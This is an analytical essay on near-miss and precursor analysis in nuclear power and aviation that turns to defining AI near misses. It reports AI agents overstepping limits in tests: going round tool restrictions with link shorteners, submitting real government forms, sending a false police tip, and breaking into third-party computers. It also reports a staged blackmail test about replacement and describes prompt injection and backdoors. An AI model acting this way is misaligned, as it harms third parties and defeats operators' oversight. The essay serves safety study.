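If each score is the chance that one event leads to an accident, analysts can add up a year's scores and treat the total as the expected number of accidents. In the first study, published in 1982, the NRC's analysts examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), or about one every 430 reactor-years. Their estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about one-fourteenth as high, which they attributed partly to more reliable systems and additional safeguards.

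The first estimate looks plausible, because American reactors had operated for a little over 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. But the analysts already knew about the accident, and one accident is weak evidence of the rate. If the true rate were a tenth of the estimate, there would still have been about a 10 per cent chance of at least one accident in that time.

Simply adding the scores also tends to overestimate the risk, because the total can include the same accident path several times. Suppose the grid supply to a plant fails five times a century. The plant has two emergency generators, each of which breaks down eight times a century and takes three months to repair, so each is out of order 2 per cent of the time. If both are broken when the grid fails, the crew fails to restore power in time 1 time in 50. All these failures are independent. Each grid failure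 then has a 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50 chance of damaging the core, which is 8 in a million, so the expected number of accidents over the century is 40 in a million.

Suppose an analyst adds up the scores from a century in which no grid failure coincides with a generator breakdown. The five grid failures score 8 in a million each, for a total of 40 in a million. The 16 generator breakdowns score about 5 in a million each, because the grid might have failed during any of them while the other generator was also broken. They add about 80 in a million, which brings the total to three times the true figure, because the analyst has counted the same accident once through the grid and once through each generator.

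*Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the simple sum with three alternative estimators, using precursors from 1990 to 1993. One is named after the risk analyst Vicki Bier, who wrote *Statistical Methods for the Use of Accident Precursor Data* (1993). The comparison can show how far the estimates differ, but not which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true accident frequency.

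Bier and Ali Mosleh also argued, and the National Academy of Engineering repeats, that a precursor without an accident is evidence of both danger and safety, because something failed and something else held. The NRC's method treats the barriers that failed as certain to fail, but assumes the barriers that worked were only as reliable as usual. This seems reasonable for judging a single event, but it is another reason for the total to come out too high when an analyst adds up many events.

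Accident paths missing from the model have the opposite effect. The NRC began including earthquakes in its scores for all broken or degraded equipment only in 2018, and high winds only in 2020. As of 2024, most of its plant models still left out fires and floods that start inside the plant, even though the Browns Ferry fire has one of the highest scores on record. Analysts assess these hazards more roughly instead. In 1990 the NRC scored 28 precursors but left another 53 potentially significant events unscored because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them. There is no reason to expect these omissions to cancel out the double counting.

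A biased total could still be used to compare years if the bias stayed the same. But the NRC has changed its models and selection rules so often that Sattison considers it inappropriate to draw overall risk trends from the reports up to 1997. Trends in more recent totals are also hard to detect, because two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, both losses of grid power, account for about 65 per cent of the risk from all of them. The NRC found no significant trend in the yearly totals and no significant increase in the number of precursors, and concluded that the plants' risk management was keeping risk flat or falling. I think this conclusion is too strong, because if the rate of such serious precursors doubled from two to four a decade, there would still be about a one in seven chance of seeing none in the next five years.

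### The corroded reactor lid

The cooling water at Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. By early 2002, acid leaking from cracked nozzles in the reactor's lid had eaten through the thick steel around one of them. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

The plant nonetheless looked good on the performance indicators it reported to the NRC, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns and the availability of safety equipment. None of them measured the thickness of the lid, just as the injury rate at Texas City did not measure the level in the tower. The precursor programme gave no warning either, because its analysts can score a fault only after someone has found it.

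The NRC did have one relevant warning. In 2001 it had asked plants about cracked nozzles, and it considered Davis-Besse one of the plants highly susceptible to cracking. According to NIRS (2002), an anti-nuclear campaign group, the plant's owner agreed to start its refuelling shutdown six weeks early, on 16 February, and to take precautions until then. One precaution was to postpone maintenance on the emergency injection pumps, which would keep them available if a nozzle broke.

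The NRC later found that this barrier was also faulty. After a large leak, the emergency pumps would have had to reuse water that collected in a sump at the bottom of the building. Debris could have clogged the sump's screen, and the high-pressure pumps might have deteriorated while recirculating the water. The analysts combined these faults with the damage to the lid to reach the score of 0.006. A calculation in 2001 that assumed normal pumps and a clear sump would have understated the danger of running the plant until February.

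As of July 2024, this was the most recent significant precursor in the United States. Seven of the events on the NRC's list happened at Davis-Besse, but the previous one there was in 1985, so a count of recent serious precursors would not have distinguished the plant from others.

### What the method requires

The method works only if analysts already know the main accident paths. An event that fits no branch of an event tree gets no score until someone builds a new tree for it. Sattison recommends treating noteworthy events that do not fit as a sign that the risk model may be inadequate. This advice is useful, but it relies on someone recognising that an event is noteworthy without help from the model.

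The calculation also needs a measured failure rate for each barrier. Plants test their emergency pumps regularly, and the NRC can combine the results from many plants. Nobody had comparable data on lids that had corroded down to the lining, so the chance that Davis-Besse's lid would burst had to come from engineering analysis. A single reactor may have too few failures to estimate a rate from, but a model that combines data by treating all reactors alike misses their differences. The first study used one set of event trees for each of the two main American reactor types. By 1994 the NRC was using 75 plant-specific models to cover just over 100 reactors.

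Finally, the design has to stay the same long enough that old records still describe the equipment in use. Reactors run for decades with many of the same kinds of pumps and valves, so test results from ten years ago can still be informative, whereas an AI agent's developers may replace its model within months. When a plant does replace a pump or change a procedure, analysts have to update their risk model and decide how much of the old failure record still applies.

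## Near-miss reporting in aviation and how reports are misread

An analyst can score an event only if someone has reported it. The law requires nuclear plants to report events, and on-site inspectors make it hard to hide them. Many near misses in aviation are harder to detect. If a crew descends too early in cloud, clears a hill and lands normally, the pilots may be the only people who know. The United States therefore relies heavily on voluntary reports, through a system it set up after a crash. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a similar crash six weeks earlier.

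### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Boeing 727, TWA Flight 514, was approaching Dulles airport near Washington through cloud. The controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without specifying an altitude, and the captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once. On the way down he noticed that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one route into the area, but after discussing this with his crew he decided that the clearance still allowed 1,800 feet. The aircraft hit a mountain 25 nautical miles west of the airport, killing all 92 people on board (Werfelman 2024, Flight Safety Foundation).

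A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area in October. According to the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, the captain looked at the side view of the approach on his chart, saw 1,800 feet, and overlooked the higher minimum that applied further out. The crew realised the mistake after landing and reported it to a new company programme, which accepted anonymous reports with a promise that no one would be punished.

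NASA's anniversary history of the reporting system, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), states that the airline shared the information with its own pilots. According to the accident report, the airline also investigated and contacted staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, in the Dulles tower. The airline's representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles out, and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. The airline then asked several of its pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. It warned its own crews that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, but there was no established way to get that warning to other airlines.

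TWA had already warned the FAA in July 1970 that clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous, because pilots and controllers disagreed about what the clearances meant. The FAA cautioned its controllers in a notice that December, promised to put the guidance into their handbooks, and cancelled the notice the following June.

At least two airlines and the regulator had some of the relevant information. Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing asked for a reporting system with immunity, saying that others had kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment.

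### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The FAA announced a near-miss reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licences, and AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the agency recognised this would discourage people from reporting their mistakes to it. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), funded by the FAA, opened on 15 April 1976.

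Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA a report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen it within five working days, and they may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name to them as proof that they reported. It eventually destroys the original. Reports that get a full analysis go into a public database without identifying details.

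If a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA can alert whoever is responsible, but it cannot order a correction. In 2023, for example, NASA issued an alert that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA arranged a correction.

The immunity is narrower than people sometimes assume. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

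- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

A pilot who enters the wrong runway by mistake therefore has a good reason to report it, even if the controller saw it happen, but gets no protection if the act was deliberate. Anyone drafting legal protection for people who report AI incidents would have to make similar distinctions.

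NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, fewer than usual. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of these, and controllers sent 266. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports.

When the number of reports was setting records, the system's director, Linda Connell, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997. Her staff reviewed every report but fully processed only 20 per cent of them.

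### Airline programmes and flight data

Many American operators also run their own aviation safety action programmes. Employees report to a committee that typically includes the company, the FAA and the union, if there is one. The committee can retrain a crew or change a company procedure, which NASA can't do. Because the reporter's employer and regulator both see the report, the programme depends on an agreement not to punish honest mistakes. Some of these programmes also send their reports to NASA, so the two systems count some of the same events.

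Flight-data monitoring doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report. Software checks the recordings from each flight and flags moments when the aircraft went outside set limits, for example by flying too fast close to the ground or extending its wing flaps too late. An airline can run this on every flight with a usable recording, so it knows both the number of events and the number of flights. One rushed approach can break several limits and produce several flags, so the airline still has to count events carefully.

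The recordings don't explain why a crew acted as it did. Software that compared the United aircraft's height with the published minimum would have detected its early descent in October 1974, but only the captain could explain that he had misread the chart and misunderstood the clearance. The software also finds only what someone has programmed it to look for, whereas pilots can report a confusing chart before anyone has flown too low because of it.

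### Why a report count is not an accident rate

The number of reports that a voluntary programme receives is a product of four things:

reports = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share of events noticed × share of noticed events that people report

Exposure is the amount of activity in which events could have occurred, such as the number of flights. The last two factors multiply to give the detection rate, the share of events that someone notices and records. Managers usually want to know the second factor, but a change in any of the others can change the count just as much.

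The table describes an invented airline whose pilots sometimes descend too early. In the first year, the airline receives 100 reports of this. In each of the other rows, one or two factors have changed.

| | Flights | Early descents per 1,000 flights | Noticed | Reported, if noticed | Early descents | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 400 | 100 |
| More flights | 150,000 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 600 | 150 |
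| Worse flying | 100,000 | 6 | 50% | 50% | 600 | 150 |
| A new cockpit warning | 100,000 | 4 | 75% | 50% | 400 | 150 |
| More trust in the programme | 100,000 | 4 | 50% | 75% | 400 | 150 |
| Worse flying and less trust | 100,000 | 6 | 50% | 33% | 600 | 100 |

Four different changes raise the count to 150, and in only one of them has each flight become more dangerous. In the last row each flight is 50 per cent more likely to include an early descent, and the count has not moved at all. (Managers can also push a count down on purpose, but here nobody has to be dishonest.)

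ASRS's yearly intake fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The drop looks mostly like a result of less flying. The longer trend has more to do with who reports. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), everyone outside the pilot and controller categories, including cabin crew, mechanics and the military, sent a total of 33 reports in March 1996. In February 2026, flight attendants alone sent 1,302. NASA had been trying to get more flight attendants to take part, so the increase does not mean that aircraft cabins became 40 times as dangerous.

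The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a safety action programme for smaller operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) records 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and recorded violations of regulations fell from six to none. The foundation suggests that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the early figures, and that training and compliance may have improved. It also concedes that members may simply be reporting less.

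That reading is reasonable, but the report count alone cannot support a stronger conclusion. The fall in violations is further evidence only if the foundation learns of violations independently of the reports. Monthly flight hours would make it possible to adjust for how much the crews flew, and flight data could help test the remaining explanations. If the recorders showed as many rushed approaches in June as in January, while reports about them fell by 30 per cent, that would mean the crews had become less likely to notice or report them.

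Health care copied incident reporting from aviation. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2015), Carl Macrae, a psychologist then at Oxford, criticised hospitals for building databases and forms while neglecting the investigations that are supposed to follow. Patient Safety Learning summarises his complaint as "we collect too much and do too little". One research group replied in *Opportunities for incident reporting* that it had analysed over 50,000 written reports from primary care in England and Wales and developed a way to learn from them. But it agreed with Macrae that getting more reports is not a worthwhile goal in itself. On either view, a rising number of reports doesn't show that a hospital has become safer.

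### How near misses become reassurance

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a full and accurate report of a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it escaped failure by luck. They rated the manager whose mission escaped by luck about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and well above the one whose mission failed.

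In another experiment, two groups received the same data on how often equipment failed, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

One lucky escape does justify a little reassurance, and it is possible to calculate how much. Suppose an airline does not know whether descending early at a certain place ends in a crash 1 time in 10 or 1 time in 1,000, and considers the two equally likely. Then one crew descends early and survives. The chance of surviving was 90 per cent if the place is dangerous and 99.9 per cent if it is not, so the probability that it is dangerous becomes

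0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 0.47.

The escape lowers the probability from 50 per cent to 47 per cent, and the airline would need 29 escapes in a row to get it below 5 per cent. The airline has also just learned that its crews make this mistake, which is likely to raise its estimate of the overall risk by more than the escape lowers it.

A near miss can make people more complacent or more cautious, depending on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and about oil rigs in the path of a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, whereas those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. An investigator's wording can therefore affect how readers respond to a near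 miss, for example if the investigator writes that "the aircraft was below the hilltops in cloud" rather than that the same flight "landed without incident".

The best-known case of misplaced reassurance is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. After several earlier flights, engineers had found O-rings scorched or eroded by the gas. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), describes how NASA and its contractor analysed this damage, decided it was tolerable, and kept flying. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept, until people expected damage that the design had never allowed for. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that it did not require anyone to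 break the rules knowingly.

The airline calculation assumes every descent carries the same risk. Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning, and cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to seal a gap. The earlier flights were therefore weaker evidence about that launch than their number suggested.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac that crossed the approach to runway 33. According to the NTSB analysis that Homendy (2026) presented to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, a helicopter above the eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane on a normal approach.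 The gap was smaller further out over the river. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

With so little room, safety depended on the helicopter crew seeing the aeroplane and keeping clear of it. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told them where it was, and the instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked to keep clear by eye. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether they could see it, and the instructor pilot gave the same answer, although the cockpit recordings suggest that the crew never knew a collision was coming. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes said he had an aircraft in sight before he had found it, if it was still far away. The NTSB thinks the accident pilot probably had the same habit, which had caused no harm before, and cites Vaughan's normalisation of deviance to explain how such a habit spreads.

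The data already included thousands of close approaches. KBIA (2025), a public radio station, reports that the NTSB found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters in 944,179 commercial take-offs, landings and other operations from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of these events, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The NTSB also examined FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 on encounters along two of the helicopter routes and found 4,067 within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet.

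None of the 85 closest events was a collision. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that fewer than about one in 28 such events ends in a collision. About 26 of these events happened each year, so the record for those three years could not rule out a rate of nearly one collision a year. The airport's longer history without a collision made such a high rate implausible, but the route's published height was enough to show that the margin was thin.

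The FAA did not lack access to the figures. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told reporters that they came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time, according to FlightGlobal. Several things seem to have kept anyone from acting on them:

- Officials reviewed near-collisions one at a time, as investigators said at a hearing that Gizmodo covered. A reviewer who looks at a single pass may find that the pilots had reported each other in sight and that nobody was hurt. The pattern appears only when someone plots the passes together.
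- FAA rules required a review of the helicopter routes every year, but the agency could not produce any record of one for Washington.
- Controllers and helicopter operators had warned about the conflict between the routes. The FAA did not act on their recommendations, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.
- The tower's staff were used to coping. Its operations manager testified that controllers would "just make it work", and the FAA did not recognise earlier audit findings there as signs of a wider problem with traffic.
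- The people who decided how many flights the airport should handle apparently did not have the figures. Congress added 10 daily flights in 2024, and Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025) reports that lawmakers seem not to have known about the near misses.

Alarms had also become somewhat less effective. The radar system gave the controller a conflict alert about 20 seconds before the collision, but the same alert had been audible during 18 of his transmissions in the previous half-hour. Researchers cited by the NTSB estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of these alerts are a nuisance. In the aeroplane, the collision-avoidance system warned of traffic but gave the pilots no commands to climb or turn, because its designers had suppressed these near the ground to avoid false alarms.

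A map the NTSB made after the accident shows encounters concentrated around the accident site, but also in areas north and south of the airport. In 2024, such a map would have identified a few dangerous areas, but not which one would have the collision. That would still have been enough for the FAA to move a route, and the FAA removed the relevant stretch within weeks of the accident.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of where such encounters happen. It also recommends that the Army start flight-data monitoring for its helicopters in civilian airspace and ask its pilots what stops them from using the reporting systems. Routine monitoring could have revealed how often helicopters flew above the route's maximum height, whether or not their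 pilots knew they were too high.

### When accidents are already very rare

René Amalberti, a French safety researcher, argued in 2001 that incident reports lose their predictive power once a system becomes very safe, with less than about one catastrophic accident in ten million operations. By then the industry has fixed the faults that caused repeated accidents. The remaining accidents have little in common and tend to combine several small, ordinary events that nobody had seen together before.

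If a system has 50 kinds of minor event, and an accident requires three of them at once, there are 19,600 possible combinations. Analysts cannot tell from reports on each kind of event which combinations are dangerous, and most combinations will never have happened. Amalberti warned that a company that responds to every incident with a new rule can make its operations so rigid that people cope worse with surprises.

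The Washington collision supports part of this argument, because no analyst could have predicted from the reports the sequence of events in its final minutes. A controller was handling two jobs, a cockpit command was suppressed, altimeters had errors that the Army had not explained to its pilots, and a helicopter crew member blocked the instruction to pass behind the airliner by pressing a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds.

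American airline flying was already extremely safe, but close approaches were still informative because the two aircraft, on crossing paths, had closed most of the distance between them. The FAA could learn from these incidents without knowing which small events would remove the last 75 feet.

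## What counts as a near miss for an AI system

Investigators of the Washington collision could measure in feet how close earlier flights had come to colliding. An AI agent's mistakes have no comparable measure, so anyone counting its near misses first has to decide whether the agent must have nearly caused harm to a person or organisation, or a breakdown in the operator's control over it, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Two definitions published in 2026 differ on which outcome counts and often put the same event in different categories.

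### Harm or loss of control

The harm-based definition comes from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which draws on incident reporting in nine American industries and divides the path to an AI accident into four stages. A hazard is a condition of the system, such as a model's tendency to delete files that get in the way of its task. It becomes a situation when the system interacts with the outside world, such as when a company gives the model access to its customer database. If the model deletes the database but the company quickly restores it from a backup, this is a near miss. The deletion is a harm event if there is no backup.

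Harm here includes damage to people, property, infrastructure, legal rights and the public interest. Wei and Heim offer this as a working definition and do not claim that it is usable as it stands.

The control-based definition appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that the US standards institute and two security agencies published on 16 October. The title refers to "super intelligence" because that is what the Trump administration calls AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. An event is a control incident if it meets three conditions:

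- An agent took a significant action.
- Nobody instructed the agent to take it.
- The action compromised a policy, control or security measure that the operator had imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The measure can be explicit or implicit.

The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and moving physical machinery without permission. The event need not affect anyone outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

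Suppose an agent in a sandbox finds an unguarded network connection and starts to use it, but a monitor stops it. This is a control near miss. If the agent gets out and copies a stranger's password but never uses it, that is a control incident, but only a near miss under the harm-based definition. If the agent instead uses the password to empty the stranger's bank account, the theft is a harm event. A medical chatbot that works exactly as its operator intended but gives a patient the wrong dose causes a harm event without a control incident.

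Comparing incident figures can also mislead, because definitions of "incident" differ. Wei and Heim count every near miss as an incident, whereas a control near-miss is by definition not a control incident.

Which definition is more useful depends on the accident one is trying to prevent. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. If that is the accident to be prevented, a control incident is a precursor even when it does no damage. The damage also depends on what the agent can do. According to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned that the same behaviours could do far more damage as models become more powerful.

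The control-based definition also has a weakness, because the operator sets the limits. A company that lets its agents do almost anything gives them few limits to breach, so it could report fewer control incidents than a more careful competitor. The terms "significant" and "implicit" also leave plenty of room for judgement, and the agencies list severity scoring as future work.

### Instructions from an attacker

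An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, an agent comparing prices might open a web page containing hidden instructions to email the user's files to a stranger. If it obeys, the agencies consider the action instructed, so they don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same rule to a backdoored model, which somebody has deliberately altered to misbehave on a certain signal.

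American law already defines attacks. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative. NIST plans to cover attacks on AI systems separately from unintended actions by agents, according to MeriTalk. In the National Law Review, a lawyer frames the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

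Excluding prompt injections makes sense for measuring a model's own tendencies. Otherwise the count would rise whenever attackers became more active, even if the model had not changed. The response differs too. A developer might retrain a model that breaks limits unprompted, but after an injection would also want to find the attacker and filter out hidden instructions.

An affected organisation may not care about the distinction. An executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls the exclusion a blind spot for companies that could become victims. He has a commercial interest, since Mitiga sells security services, but the complaint is reasonable. Wei and Heim also leave out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so a company that relied only on these two definitions could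 miss prompt injections altogether. The same sandbox and permissions often have to stop both injected and uninstructed actions. A blocked injection is therefore evidence about how well those barriers work, and a company could record it under a separate heading.

The line between an incident and a near miss differs across the legal categories. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes an imminent threat to a computer system. When a firewall stops an agent from breaking into a database, the event could therefore count as a cybersecurity incident if an attacker directed the agent, but only as a control near-miss if nobody did.

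### Anthropic's disclosures

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and in September a fourth case. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes less serious events. Models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-browsing tool. The company said these cases had minimal real-world impact. It described most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

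In one test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the form there. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which relays a Bloomberg report, states that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website, and that the department processed none of them. These may be the same events, but Anthropic has not named the site in the practice-form case.

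If they are the same, the visa applications fit the control-based definition fairly well. Nobody told the model to use the real site, and the practice copy existed so that it wouldn't. Under the harm-based definition, the applications are a near miss. Neither definition settles whether they count as one event or 20, which would greatly affect an annual count. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, but his own tally of company reports and documented instances is more than 80.

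The false homicide tip is harder to classify. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later.

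Haiku 4.5 had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but none against submitting forms in general. The tip was therefore a control incident only if a false statement to the police counts as destructive or the operator had an implicit rule against it. Most people would probably accept the implicit rule, but then the definition depends on what an investigator thinks the operator would have forbidden if it had thought of it. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had an explicit instruction to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. This looks like an honest mistake, but it still counts as a breach because the definition does not require intent.

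The third case is one of the three break-ins from July. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left them connected. The operator had told an unreleased model to attack a different target, but it attacked a real organisation, identified it as outside the test, and stopped. Anthropic included this among the cases in which its models gained unauthorised access, so it was a control incident rather than a near miss, even though the model stopped. It was also a harm event if unauthorised access counts as harm.

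The table adds four other cases. In some of them the classification is a matter of judgement.

| Event | Setting | Harm-based | Control-based | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude agents file 20 incomplete visa applications | Probably a test | Near miss | Incident, if significant | The State Department did not process them |
| Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | Test on live websites | Near miss | Incident, if an implicit rule forbade it | The police website's spam filter |
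| An unreleased model attacks a real organisation, then stops | Test with an accidental internet connection | Harm event, if access alone is harm | Incident | The model's restraint |
| Opus 4.6 takes over a stranger's computer | Test with an accidental internet connection | Harm event | Incident | No known barrier |
| Mythos Preview runs commands on a university server | Test | Near miss | Incident | No known barrier, but the model only used the access to finish a calculation |
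| Mythos 5 gets public data from a state agency without paying the fee | Internal use | Minor harm event at most | Unclear, because the limit was the agency's | No known barrier |
| Several models use link shorteners to get around a limit on web addresses | Tests or internal use | Hazard or situation | Incident, if significant | No attack took advantage of the gap |

The link shorteners show the difference between the definitions most clearly. Anthropic had limited the length of web addresses in some of its tools, partly to block injection attacks. Using link shorteners to get around the limit harmed nobody and may not have come close to harming anyone, but it defeated a security measure.

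### What stopped the harm

A near miss is evidence that a barrier works only if the barrier stopped it. In one case in the table, the model's restraint limited the harm, and in two others an outside organisation's procedures or software did. There is no sign in any of them that a person stepped in to stop the agent, or that one of Anthropic's own technical limits held.

Anthropic's limits may still work some of the time. If a network filter blocks an agent's attempt to submit a form, the attempt is unlikely to appear in a list of events on real websites because it never reached one. Such attempts could be control near misses, and they would probably make up most of the total. The federal guidance recommends preserving rejected actions and tool calls when investigating an incident, according to the National Law Review. If companies kept these records routinely, they could see how often their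 barriers held as well as how often they failed.

For the police department, the Philadelphia spam filter was a technical limit that worked as designed. Anthropic, however, was largely lucky, because it neither controlled the filter nor knew that its model would need it, and another city's website might not have had one. The visa applications are similar. The incomplete ones failed, but it isn't clear that anything would have stopped complete ones at the same stage.

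At the university, the model had found a script that returned any file requested, including the script's own code. In that code it found a flaw that let it run commands, which it used to complete its calculations. With a different task, the model could have used the same access to do serious damage, and there is no sign that anything would have prevented it.

The model that broke off its attack is the most encouraging case, because its restraint worked after the sandbox had failed. Anthropic saw this as a sign of progress but said more testing was needed. One success is weak evidence, and this kind of restraint only works if the model recognises that the target is real. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes a case in which the model did not. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was taking part in a capture-the-flag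 exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice computer. The model accidentally made the practice computer unreachable, then tried and failed eight times to exit the task. It then found a third party's machine on the internet, used a password it found there to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and viewed one person's private information.

Only 1 per cent of the blocks in the model's written reasoning considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model answered 79 per cent of the time that the machine had been built for the exercise, and 21 per cent of the time that it was real but still part of the exercise. It never answered that the machine probably belonged to someone else.

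The sandbox and the model's restraint were not independent barriers here. The testers wrongly believed there was no internet connection, so they left the connection open and told the model that it could not reach any real computers. As at Three Mile Island, one misunderstanding weakened two barriers, so multiplying their usual failure rates would understate the risk.

### Staged tests and real events

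All the events in the table were unplanned, even though most happened during tests. Nobody intended a real police department to receive a tip, or OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. In an elicited result, by contrast, the model misbehaves in a situation that testers set up to see whether it would.

In a well-known 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company, with emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. According to Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail*, the model often threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic noted that it had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The engineer did not exist, so no one came close to being harmed. The test is a hazard under Wei and Heim's own four stages, but they mention it in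 a list of "high-profile cases of harm", next to a $25.6 million scam and the accidental deletion of a company's code.

Events in ordinary use form another category. Mythos 5 got the state agency's data while helping an Anthropic researcher with work, not during a test. Such events are the most direct evidence of what customers might encounter, and a company can compare how many occur with the number of ordinary tasks its agents carried out. Unplanned events during tests need a separate count because tests often involve unusual tasks, such as breaking into computers.

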